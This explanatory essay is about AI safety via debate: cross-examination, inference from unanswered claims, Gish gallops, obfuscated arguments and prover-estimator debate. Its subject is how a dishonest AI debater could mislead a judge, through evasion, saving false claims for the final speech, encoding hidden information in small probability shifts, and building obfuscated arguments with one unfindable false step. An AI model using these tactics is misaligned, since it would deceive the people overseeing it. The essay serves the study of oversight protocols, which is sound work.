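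The team had not tested this second method. They wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no figures for how often judges were right with and without it. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work with human debaters. The work is reasonable evidence that ambiguity is a problem, but weak evidence about how much cross-examination reduces it.

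### Tests with language models

Published tests of saved-copy questioning in front of a debate judge are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. The available experiments mostly test parts of the idea, such as whether questions expose inconsistencies or whether removing earlier context helps.

In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen, Hamri and colleagues had one language model question another over several turns about a factual claim the second model had made. They reasoned that a false claim would probably conflict with other things that model said. Their method detected errors better than existing methods on four benchmarks, often by a large margin. There was no opposing debater, so the results don't show how a judge would treat an inconsistency that an opponent had selected.

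*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) describes a more controlled version of cross-examination, in which a model gets a complex question and then a simpler one that depends on the same critical fact. A correct answer to the simple question that contradicts the model's answer to the complex one may indicate deception. The follow-up relies only on the model's visible answers, because showing the model its earlier reasoning would test self-correction instead. Saved-copy questioning withholds later context for a similar reason.

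*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh context helps a model find mistakes in its own work. The experiment used 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) containing 150 deliberate errors. It scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly lower than the fresh session's score. Removing context may help, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect. The model also had no incentive to defend a false answer, as a debater might.

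The questioner also has to ask good questions. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes models that write follow-up questions to check whether another model's explanations are consistent. Three people from a group of eight scored each question from 0 to 4. A poor question is much harder to spot than a missing one, which is easy to detect automatically. In a debate, a judge might wrongly take a harmless answer to a poor question as a sign that the claim survived scrutiny.

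In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), evaluators preferred the AI prosecutor to the human one on lawful questioning in 40% of cases, and the AI judge on controlling cross-examination in 55%. These ratings concern legal procedure, such as avoiding leading questions, not whether the questioning led to correct verdicts.

### What the limits leave open

The copy may refuse to commit to an answer. If asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, it could reply that neither description is correct. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge the evasive answer. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true should be unable to rely on it later. The team acknowledged that a dishonest strategy combining evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rules.

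The judge must also decide whether a refusal is evasive. An honest physicist might reject both options because the question is badly framed, and a judge who doesn't know the physics may be unable to tell the difference. *PICon* (2026) is stricter when questioning AI agents that play fictional people. Its questioner assumes from the start that the identity is invented, asks for details such as an employer's name and then a manager's, and treats hedging and vagueness as signs of fabrication. That makes sense when the agent is known to be playing a part, but a debate judge who applied the same rule would also penalize honest debaters for expressing justified uncertainty.

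A limit on the number of attempts makes evasion easier. If the copy evades a question 95% of the time, ten attempts would produce only evasions about 60% of the time. Each ambiguous term would also need its own question, and each exchange Bob shows takes the place of an argument he could have made. The team argued that cross-examination can also handle ambiguities too complex for one question, but called this argument "hand-wavy".

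Other answers never reach the judge because the questioner chooses not to show them. This helps an honest questioner expose a debater who keeps changing position, but it also lets a dishonest one exploit an occasional slip. If an honest debater's copy gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, ten attempts at one question have about an 18% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. Ten attempts at each of five questions raise the chance to about 64%. The judge sees one damaging answer and may not know that the copy gave the opposite answer nine times. If the questioner shows nothing, the judge can't tell whether they asked no questions or got answers that didn't help their case.

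Some misleading behaviour never produces a contradiction. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the 2024 protocol for computations that involve chance. If Bob disputes one of Alice's stated probabilities, she loses only if it is off by at least a set margin, which is 1/600 when K = 1. Alice can shift each probability by less than this, in a pattern that conveys information about an unrelated matter. Each shift conveys very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while her chance of winning stays acceptable.

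The proposed remedy is for the cross-examiner to also compare Alice's answers across a moving window of rounds and look for persistent deviations. This narrows the range of shifts she can make undetected, but it gives the judge more work and does not guarantee that the transcript conveys nothing else. The analysis is theoretical and includes no tests on language models.

Even a real inconsistency may not settle the debate if Bob raises it in the last round. Under the OpenAI rules, he can show the copy's answer as his argument, and Alice can object that she used the term in a different sense. Her explanation might be true, or it might be another evasion. Because the depth limit is at zero, Bob can't challenge it, and the judge has to decide whether to accept an explanation that nobody has examined.

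American policy debate, a competitive format for teams of two, leaves time to argue about such answers. Three minutes of cross-examination follow each of the four opening speeches, and then there are four rebuttal speeches. Debaters may not introduce new arguments in the rebuttals, but they can discuss what an opponent admitted. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends this structure as a model for AI debate but reports no experiment. One researcher replied that extra roles and rules could make a protocol harder to analyse and reduce the benefits of training a model against itself.

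## What a judge can infer from a claim nobody answered

When a debate ends on an unexamined explanation, the judge still has to decide how far to believe it. The lack of a reply helps only if the other debater could have replied. In the holiday debate, if Alice resigned, her silence about the expedited passport suggests that she had no good answer. But the judge can infer nothing from it if the turn limit cut her off, because she would have been silent whether Bob's claim was true or false.

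### How much a missing reply is worth

Many cases fall between these two. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a figure for them from four numbers:

- p is the probability the judge gave the claim before considering whether anyone had replied.
- c is the chance that the opponent could get to the claim, with a turn left and enough room in it.
- a is the chance that an opponent who could get to a true claim would attack it.
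- b is the chance that an opponent who could get to a false claim would attack it.

A true claim can go unanswered because the opponent had no opportunity, which has probability 1 − c, or because the opponent had one and didn't use it, which has probability c(1 − a). Together these come to 1 − ca. For a false claim the total is 1 − cb. So

P(true, given no reply) = p(1 − ca) / [p(1 − ca) + (1 − p)(1 − cb)].

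Suppose, for illustration, that the judge starts at p = 0.5 and the opponent attacks 20% of the true claims within reach and 90% of the false ones.

| c | Unanswered, out of 100 true claims | Unanswered, out of 100 false claims | P(true, given no reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 82 | 19 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 55 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 94 | 73 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

The bottom row is the last speech, where silence leaves the judge's estimate unchanged. But the figure has already fallen a long way by the middle of the table. When c drops from 1 to 0.9, the number of false claims that survive nearly doubles, because the opponent can't answer ten of the hundred and misses nine of the other ninety. A judge who wants to be 80% sure of an unanswered claim needs c to be at least 0.88.

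The starting probability also matters. If a claim seemed only 10% likely at first, silence from an opponent who could certainly have replied raises that probability to 47%, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

A judge can also infer little from the silence of an opponent who has plenty of room to reply but rarely recognises errors. Such an opponent might attack 30% of false claims and 20% of true ones. Even with c = 1, silence then raises the judge's confidence in a claim only from 50% to 53%. If the opponent attacks true and false claims equally often, silence gives the judge no information. a can even be larger than b, because a debater who is short of words may ignore a weak false claim and attack a true one that is hurting their case. Silence is then a reason to doubt the claim.

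Elasky and colleagues require a critic with no objection to say that it agrees, so the judge doesn't have to guess c. The judge still needs some idea of b, because a critic who can't find the bug will also agree.

### False claims in the places nobody can reach

The formula uses the same c for true and false claims. This is reasonable if debaters put their claims in no particular order, but a debater who wants to win with a false claim has a reason to make it at a point when the opponent can't answer.

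Suppose Alice makes 100 claims over many debates, 50 true and 50 false. She makes half the claims in early speeches, which Bob can always answer, and half in final speeches, which he never can. If she placed them regardless of truth, c would be 0.5 and an unanswered claim would have a 62% chance of being true. Instead, she saves 40 of the false claims for her final speeches and makes 40 of the true ones early. Bob attacks at the same rates as before.

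| Where Alice made the claim | True claims left unanswered | False claims left unanswered | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early speeches | 32 | 1 | 97% |
| Final speeches | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Both together | 42 | 41 | 51% |

A judge who knows that Bob could answer half of Alice's claims, but not that she chose which half, will believe the unanswered ones too readily. If the judge remembers that nobody can answer a final speech, they will ignore Bob's silence and return to a 50% chance that each claim is true, which is still too high because only 20% of those claims are true. The judge has to start from a lower p for final speeches. This will sometimes hurt honest debaters, who may also think of a good point late.

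Student debaters found a similar tactic in the early years of American college debating. Jacobs (2020) explains in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model* that each side once had a total amount of speaking time to divide as it liked. The affirmative side, which argues for the motion, had the closing speech, and some affirmative teams gave a thin opening speech and then overwhelmed their opponents in rebuttal. By the 1920s this had annoyed people enough that organisers put a time limit on each speech. Later formats also restrict new arguments near the end. AI critics that have learned to save their attack for last raise the same difficulty in training.

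### The dropped argument

In American policy debate, judges usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded, and debaters say the silent team has "dropped" it. Jacobs quotes the debate writer R. E. Edwards, who calls the duty to answer the burden of rejoinder, under which the judge assumes an argument is true until the other team answers it. Everyone in the round keeps a flowsheet, a page of notes that lists the arguments in order with the replies beside them, so a missing reply is easy to see.

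Jacobs traces the convention to ordinary conversation, in which people generally take a statement as accepted if nobody objects. Debaters must therefore object to anything they don't accept, and judges should not do it for them. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a dropped argument counts as valid even if the judge disagrees with it, because pointing out the error was the other team's job.

Treating an unanswered claim as conceded is a fair way to score debaters. A team that overlooks a bad argument has debated worse than one that spots it, so it can lose the point even if nobody thinks the argument was right. Jacobs notes that judges at the first intercollegiate debates had instructions to decide on the merits of the debate "without regard to the merits of the question". The judge of an AI debate, by contrast, has to decide whether the answer is correct, and a missing reply is only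 evidence about that, which may be weak.

The convention is a good guide to the truth only if the silent team could have exposed an error in the claim. Jacobs describes an ideal in which debaters with enough competence, motivation and time argue until they have exhausted the question. In the formula, competence and motivation raise b, and time raises c. Real rounds have fixed speech lengths, and a fast speaker can make more arguments than the other side has time to answer.

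The convention is also unclear about what debaters call a double drop, where Bob doesn't answer one of Alice's points and she never mentions it again. Jacobs finds no clear answer in the textbooks about whether the point still counts. Alice, like Bob, may have run out of time. But if she had time to press a point that Bob had apparently conceded and chose not to, the judge has some reason to wonder whether she believed it.

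Some leagues apply the convention less strictly. *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2025), from the American Christian debate league NCFCA, advises judges not to expect an answer to every argument. Debaters have limited time and must choose which arguments to answer, so a team can leave a minor argument unanswered and still win the round if a more important argument outweighs it.

The manual for the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC, 2023) distinguishes between teams that could have answered an argument and teams that couldn't. If a team could have replied and didn't, judges should give the argument the same weight as when the speaker first made it, unless it was wildly implausible. A team shouldn't lose just because the others ignored its arguments and the debate "moved on". But some teams have no chance to reply. Each debate has four teams, two on each side, and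 a team that speaks early has no later speech in which to answer the last team on the other side. Its members can only offer short interjections, which the speaker may refuse.

In such cases, WUDC asks judges to estimate how well the argument would have stood up to a reply. They should start from material already in the debate, such as an earlier argument that the later team never dealt with. They should also check whether the later team accepted interjections, because a team that deliberately shut its opponents out has made its own case less persuasive. This procedure is close to estimating c and then guessing at the missing exchange. WUDC calls it a last resort, since judges would be replacing the debaters' reasoning with their own.

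An experienced judge can often guess how a debate about compulsory voting would have continued, but a judge supervising an AI system that knows far more physics can't be expected to do the same for a physics argument. Such guesses are therefore hardest to make in the cases where developers want debate to help.

### The unchallenged witness

Under a comparable rule in English civil courts, a party that wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must normally challenge the witness about it in cross-examination. The rule is named after *Browne v Dunn*, an 1893 libel case in which a lawyer asked the jury to disbelieve witnesses without having questioned them about the supposed falsehood. In *Griffiths v TUI (UK) Ltd* (2023), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the rule covers expert witnesses and isn't limited to accusations of dishonesty.

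Peter Griffiths fell ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey and sued the travel company, TUI. His expert, Professor Pennington, concluded that food or drink at the hotel was the likely cause. TUI called no expert and didn't ask to cross-examine Pennington. At the end of the trial, it argued that Pennington's report had too many gaps to prove the case, and the trial judge agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result, holding that Griffiths had not had a fair trial.

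In this case, TUI had not answered Pennington's report, and Pennington had not answered TUI's criticisms of it. TUI could have answered, but it decided not to use a report it had obtained from a microbiologist, and its written questions to Pennington didn't raise the criticisms it later made. Pennington couldn't answer those criticisms because Griffiths's lawyers first learned of them on the eve of the trial, too late to bring him to court. The Supreme Court held TUI to its choice, and thought that Pennington might well have explained himself more clearly if someone had asked.

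The rule has exceptions, and the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2023) gives seven without claiming that the list is complete. Four concern evidence with a defect that a judge can see without hearing the witness:

- Testimony about the facts is manifestly unbelievable.
- An expert states an opinion with no reasoning behind it.
- An expert report contains an obvious mistake.
- An expert has relied on facts that the witnesses contradict.

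In these cases, the formula's p is so low that the lack of an answer can't make the claim credible. The other exceptions cover points too minor to need an answer, experts who have already had a fair chance to respond in some other way, and reports that break the court's rules on expert evidence.

Lack of time can also relax the rule. The Supreme Court drew on *Chen v Ng*, a 2017 appeal in which the trial judge had limited the time for cross-examination and the witness needed an interpreter. The appeal judges accepted that a lawyer can't put every possible reason for disbelief to a witness. They still found the trial unfair, because the trial judge's two reasons for disbelieving the witness were central to the dispute and the lawyer could reasonably have been expected to raise them. A time limit excuses silence on minor points more than on central ones, and a debater with 150 words should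 likewise respond to the claim on which the answer depends.

If a lawyer questions a witness but leaves out something relevant, the court may recall the witness to be questioned about it. The court then hears the missing exchange and doesn't have to guess how it would have gone.

The Supreme Court judges looked at Pennington's reasons rather than accepting his conclusion just because nobody had challenged it. Tests had found the parasite giardia, which is common in Turkey, and the illness had begun within its incubation period. The judges found the report terse but good enough to make Griffiths's case more likely than not. They also doubted that an expert's unchallenged bare assertion would help a court, unless the other side had in effect admitted it was correct.

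The court rule therefore depends on both sides having professional lawyers who know they must challenge what they dispute, months to prepare, and the chance to hire experts. It also depends on the judge being able to follow the reasons once an expert has explained them. An AI debate may have two well-matched experts, but the critic might get only one short speech, and the judge might not be able to follow the reasons at all.

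American judges have been wary of drawing conclusions from silence when people have little reason to speak. In *United States v. Hale* (1975), police arrested a man for robbery, told him he had a right to remain silent, and asked where he got the $158 he was carrying. He didn't answer. At his trial he said his wife had given him about $150 to buy money orders, and the prosecutor made him admit that he hadn't told the police this. The US Supreme Court held that his silence proved very little. Failing to contest a statement is evidence of agreement only if it would have been natural to object, and a suspect may be silent because he is frightened, hasn't understood the question or is relying on his right.

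The US Supreme Court also thought that jurors were likely to give the silence much more weight than it deserved, even after hearing the reasons for it. This was the justices' opinion, not an experimental result, and it concerned people under arrest. But if judges of AI debates make the same mistake, telling them that a debater had run out of turns may not correct it.

Chief Justice Burger agreed with the outcome but objected to an earlier ruling's claim that innocent people are more likely to stay silent in secret proceedings than in open court. He said no data supported this and there was no basis for a general probability in either direction. Anyone who applies the formula has to answer the same objection, because a and b describe how particular opponents behave, and intuition is a poor guide to that.

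### Conceded or merely unproved

One reason to treat unanswered claims as conceded is that the judge can't assess every claim unaided. If they could, there would be little need for a debate. A judge who follows this dropped-argument convention only has to keep track of who answered what. The convention also reduces the influence of the judge's own prejudices and rewards debaters who read carefully and reply to everything important.

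Allowing a judge to accept some unanswered claims also protects true claims. If silence left every claim unproved, a dishonest debater could defeat a strong, true argument by ignoring it.

TUI's lawyers argued that Griffiths had to prove his case, and that evidence that fell short didn't become sufficient because nobody had cross-examined the witness. Requiring a challenge, they said, would only give him another chance to improve it. The Supreme Court rejected this as a reason to excuse TUI, but the argument has more force when the silent side had no chance to respond. A debater shouldn't gain from making a false claim in the last speech, when nobody can answer it, or lose points only because they reached the word limit.

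But debaters adapt to whichever rule the judge uses, which changes a and b. Suppose that under a strict concession rule, Bob becomes afraid to leave anything unanswered. He now attacks 95% of the false claims he can get to, up from 90%, but also 80% of the true ones, up from 20%. With p = 0.5 and c = 1, an unanswered claim has an 80% chance of being true, down from 89%. The judge also sees fewer unanswered claims and has to sort through many more bad objections.

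If the judge treats silence as leaving a claim unproved, Bob has less reason to reply. He might even prefer to say nothing, since an objection gives Alice a chance to strengthen her argument. Suppose he now attacks half of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones. An unanswered claim then has a 64% chance of being true, and the judge no longer hears many of the objections that would have exposed false claims. The sizes of both effects are guesses, but their directions are plausible, and they suggest that either rule can make silence less informative.

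A judge can reasonably treat an unanswered claim as conceded when a capable opponent had a turn, enough room and a reason to object. If the opponent had no turn, the judge should treat the claim as unproved, and perhaps with suspicion if the speaker chose to hold it back until then. WUDC and the English courts both draw roughly this distinction, as did the OpenAI team, which told judges to rely on concessions only when the debate had not reached its depth limit.

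To apply it, the judge needs to know who could have replied to what. The judge can roughly estimate c from the order of speeches and the word limits, but can't tell from them whether the opponent would have recognised the error. Developers could estimate a and b by running debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the opponent attacks true and false claims. Those rates might not hold for harder questions, where nobody has an answer to check against and a debater may be much worse at noticing errors.

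## Too many claims to answer, and flaws nobody can find

A debater who still has a turn may leave a false claim unanswered because they don't have room to address it or because they can't find the flaw in it. A longer speech can help with the first problem but does little for the second.

### Ten claims and three replies

Suppose each speech is limited to 150 words. Alice can state a bare claim in 15 words, while Bob needs 50 to explain what is wrong with one. Alice makes ten claims and Bob answers three, leaving seven unanswered.

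Raising the word limit for both debaters doesn't help. At 300 words, Alice can make twenty claims and Bob can answer six, which leaves fourteen unanswered. The share he can answer stays at 30%, because a claim takes 15 words and an answer takes 50. To answer the original ten, he would need 500 words, or four speeches of 150 words during which Alice added nothing new. The OpenAI rules limited the problem by allowing only two to four supporting claims in each argument. Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs made the critic's position harder, since only the critic had a word limit.

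Public debaters call this tactic the Gish gallop. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term in 1994 after the creationist Duane Gish, who overwhelmed opponents with more arguments than they had time to address. The journalist Mehdi Hasan advises the opponent to pick the weakest claim, refute it, refuse to move on until the audience has seen it fail, and tell the audience what the speaker is doing. This can work if the audience concludes that the other claims are probably no better. But if the speaker made ten claims, a judge who scores each one separately would still credit the other nine.

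In American competitive debate, where dropped arguments usually count as conceded, speakers make more claims than their opponents can answer by talking extremely fast, which debaters call spreading. The timetable can add to the pressure. In high-school policy debate, an affirmative speaker typically has five minutes to answer two consecutive negative speeches, one of eight minutes and one of five. Defenders of spreading say it allows deeper debates. Organisers who disagreed have created slower formats, including one from 2016 that requires a conversational speed. AI debaters with a word limit gain nothing by talking faster, but they can still fill a speech with short claims.

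Direct tests of this tactic on language-model judges are hard to find. Such a test would present the same case as a few developed claims or as many bare ones, at equal length. The nearest evidence is about length. Khan and colleagues found that longer arguments were more persuasive to model judges, and attributed this partly to a bias towards wordy answers. They also found that judges were less accurate when debaters couldn't support their claims with verified quotes from the story. Requiring a quote for every claim would make it harder to present many bare claims, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

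*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests two reasons why models' judgments of an answer can become less robust when several models debate it first. The debates may produce a lot of redundant text, and the models may organise their discussion around a claim that someone introduced early and kept repeating. Both would help a debater who makes too many claims to answer, but they are only possible explanations, supported by a few cases.

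Some instructions to debaters may make the problem worse. The prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) requires debaters to quote and address every disagreement, and warns that the judge will penalize new arguments that ignore the opponent's points. Alice would break neither rule by opening with ten claims, because she has nothing to address yet, but Bob would break the first rule with each of the seven claims he leaves unanswered.

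### When one exposed falsehood decides the debate

Bob may not need to answer all ten claims. If a debater loses as soon as the judge finds one of their claims false, Bob can use his 50 words on the one he can refute most clearly. Alice then has a reason to make fewer claims, because each additional falsehood gives Bob another claim he can refute. The 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses this rule when Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one step.

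This works only if the judge can check the claim Bob picks and treats that one ruling as final, even if Alice's other nine claims sound impressive. Bob must also lose if the claim is true. Otherwise he could object to something in every argument without risk.

The rule makes most sense when the conclusion depends on every claim, as in a computation. A case for a new drug might instead rest on ten studies, any nine of which would be enough. If one study is seriously flawed, Alice's claim about it is false, but her conclusion may still be right.

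Honest debaters also make mistakes. If each of Alice's claims has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an argument with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error. With 100 claims, the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. Under a strict version of the rule, a capable opponent would beat nearly every long argument, even those with correct conclusions. The error might be trivial, such as saying "40" instead of "about 40" when the true figure is 43. Training debaters under this rule could teach them to search for such slips and ignore whether the answer is right.

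A margin for error, like the one in the 2024 protocol for computations that involve chance, can protect honest debaters. But the judge has to measure the true probability precisely enough to tell whether Alice is within the margin. Under the formula that Holland and colleagues reproduce, this takes millions of sampled judgements even in a simple case with K = 1. That number comes from a mathematical proof, and a practical system might need far fewer. But a smaller margin will always need more samples.

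The rule also depends on Bob knowing which claim to pick. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains why this is hard in recursive debates. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice can write the 1,000 large steps, let Bob dispute one, and expand only that one, for a total of 2,000. But she can include large steps whose truth neither debater can determine. If exactly one of them is false, Bob may have to expand all 1,000 to find it.

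### A false claim that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, though both may know it exists.

Their illustration is an argument about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. Bob, the honest debater, proves that the test works. Alice claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and Bob is supposed to be unable to say which claim is false.

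The example needs a small repair. One of RSA-2048's two prime factors is below its square root and the other is above. If X is below the square root, Bob can safely attack the claim that there is no factor above X. If X is above the square root, he can safely attack the claim that there is no factor below X. Alice can avoid this by discussing only numbers up to the square root, a range that contains exactly one of the primes. She can then divide this range into 1,024 intervals that all seem equally likely to contain the prime, and claim that each contains no factor. Of these claims, 1,023 are true.

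Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. Bob might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about primality testing are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for his proof, while his failure to find the factors wouldn't be evidence for her argument. They worry more about arguments in which the judge can't see this difference.

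### One false leaf among 1,024

They also give a construction in formal logic that produces such arguments to any depth. Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks an unrelated statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F, so one of them must be wrong. If A is false, claim 1 is wrong. If A is true, claim 2 is wrong, because claim 2 would then imply F. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

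Alice can split each claim again in much the same way. To defend any statement S, she picks another uncertain statement B and makes these two claims:

- If B, then S.
- If "if B, then S" is true, then S is true.

When S is true, both claims are true, but when S is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. In formal logic, "if B, then S" is false only when B is true and S is false. Suppose she splits claim 1 using B and claim 2 using another uncertain statement, C. She now has four claims, one of which is false.

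| A | Statement that decides the rest | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If "if B, then A" is true, then A is true |
| True | C is true | If C, then "if A, then F" |
| True | C is false | If "if C, then 'if A, then F'" is true, then "if A, then F" is true |

Each row has a probability of 25%. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice's argument ends in 1,024 claims, called leaves, and exactly one is false. Each leaf has a 99.9% chance of being true, so Bob can't honestly give the judge a strong reason to doubt any particular one.

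A judge who checks ten of the 1,024 leaves at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. The judge needs 512 checks for an even chance and 973 for a 95% chance, which is almost as much work as reading the whole argument.

Debaters can do something similar in ordinary language. They choose a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. Alice is then defending a true claim if the sub-claim is true, and has a useful falsehood to build on if it is false. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying.

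### Why extra rounds don't expose the flaw

In the earlier example with 173 primes, Bob could count the primes in each half, so every round brought him closer to the mistake. Here he has to guess, with a 50% chance each round of choosing the half with the false leaf, so his chance of still being on the right path after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. After one wrong guess, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, which Alice can defend honestly.

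Letting the debaters speak for longer about the whole argument doesn't help much either. Bob can repeat that at least one leaf must be wrong, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument. If that argument has 1,024 steps, the opponent can claim to know from experience that the conclusion is wrong, and say that finding the error would take too long.

The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases, because every leaf that anyone checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every leaf in the dishonest one. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that an argument is equally likely to have no false leaf or exactly one. If ten randomly chosen leaves all turn out to be correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.2%.

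Honest debaters can need long arguments that don't reflect how they reached their answer, so a judge who distrusts arguments for either reason may distrust honest ones too. A physicist may know the answer from an intuition built up over years and still have to construct a long argument to explain it to someone without that experience. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest physics arguments in which less than half of the structure already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

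One reader of their post suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes replied that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, an expert might feel that an approach will make a problem messy without being able to say why. The same reader asked whether independent experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes said the team hadn't tested this systematically. The team therefore showed that people can build convincing examples, but not how often other experts would miss the flaws in them.

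Bob could also test whether Alice can answer the sort of question her argument depends on. With RSA-2048, he could multiply two large primes of his choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain the factors of the result. Because he already knows the answer, he can expose her if she guesses. If she says she doesn't know, the judge has some reason to doubt her claims about the original number. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls this a trapdoor question.

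The post also explains where this fails. In some computer puzzles, the solver has to find an input that a scrambling function (a cryptographic hash) will turn into a particular output. Bob can make a solved example by picking an input and calculating its output, but if the puzzle fixes the output, he has to solve the puzzle first. Any example he makes also has to look like the original problem. A reader asked why Alice couldn't answer "I don't know" to the test question. The reply was that this would count against her only if the two questions were related in difficulty, and that nobody yet knew how to define that relationship usefully.

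Buhl and colleagues' safety case for using debate in training depends on a solution to this problem. Its other conditions include good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviours.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob, the estimator, only has to give sensible probabilities rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. The current rules come from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

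1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small starting payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. He can say, for example, that exactly one of four is false but that he doesn't know which.
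4. Another random draw uses these probabilities to mark each sub-claim true or false, and an agreed rule works out what this means for the current claim. If the results differ on average from the probability Bob gave earlier, Alice gains by having named the direction of his error and loses by having named the wrong one.
5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.
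6. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's probabilities. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the ruling, so she can't adapt it to what happened earlier.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. For example, Bob might say that a claim is 80% likely and then give probabilities for its sub-claims that imply it is only 60% likely. If Alice said that 80% was too high, she gains 0.2 on average, multiplied by that round's weight. The weights increase each round so that Bob loses more from an error he can no longer hide than he gained by hiding it.

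Now suppose Alice uses the RSA argument. She says the number is prime, and Bob gives this zero probability, so she gets no starting payment. She divides the range into four parts and claims that none contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one of these claims is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing on average. After five rounds there are 1,024 possible intervals, and Bob says there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that the one she chose contains no factor.

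Suppose the judge can check that interval and Alice says that Bob's probability is too low. She will probably be right and gain 1/1,024. But if she chose the interval with the factor, she loses 1,023/1,024. Since she doesn't know where the factor is, her expected gain is zero. If she had honestly said that the number wasn't prime, she would have received the starting payment. Bob has made the dishonest answer unprofitable without finding the factor.

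### What stability means and why honest arguments need it

The protocol has to reward honest arguments as well. For this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable, which means that small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose someone changes the correct answers to the sub-claims at random, so that each has a chance of at most ε of becoming wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

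P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

In the earlier example where two-thirds of published papers support an assumption and a majority is enough, ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of error, but the proof always fails.

A dishonest Bob can use this against an honest Alice. Suppose she gives a correct proof with 100 steps, and he says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one unknown step is wrong. He can give every step a 99% chance of being correct without contradicting himself. Alice knows that all the steps are right, but she can dispute only one, and his probability for that step is off by one percentage point. To make up for what he gained by lying about the conclusion, her payment would have to grow by a factor of 100 in the next round. The protocol fixes this factor, ρ, in advance,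 so if it were designed with ρ = 4, it would reject her correct proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because Bob can still win against a false argument that is unstable. They also argue that people should distrust arguments that depend on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. For precise subjects such as mathematics, they suggest debaters could give proofs for a computer to check and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

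If Alice can answer all the sub-claims and her argument is stable, an honest strategy guarantees her an average payment of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096. If she often lies, Bob can keep her average below that with the right strategy. Training would have to detect this small difference even though payments in the final round can be as large as 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of ρ^d debates, or about a thousand in this example.

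### Objections to prover-estimator debate

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 post but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. The difficulty there was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Stability excludes long proofs and other arguments that need every step to be right.

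The protocol removes a reason for Alice to use an obfuscated argument, but it doesn't let the judge accept a correct argument with the same structure. This seems to be the most important limitation, and how much it matters depends on whether useful questions usually have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. But a judge may not know whether the evidence is independent, since ten studies could all rely on the same faulty dataset.

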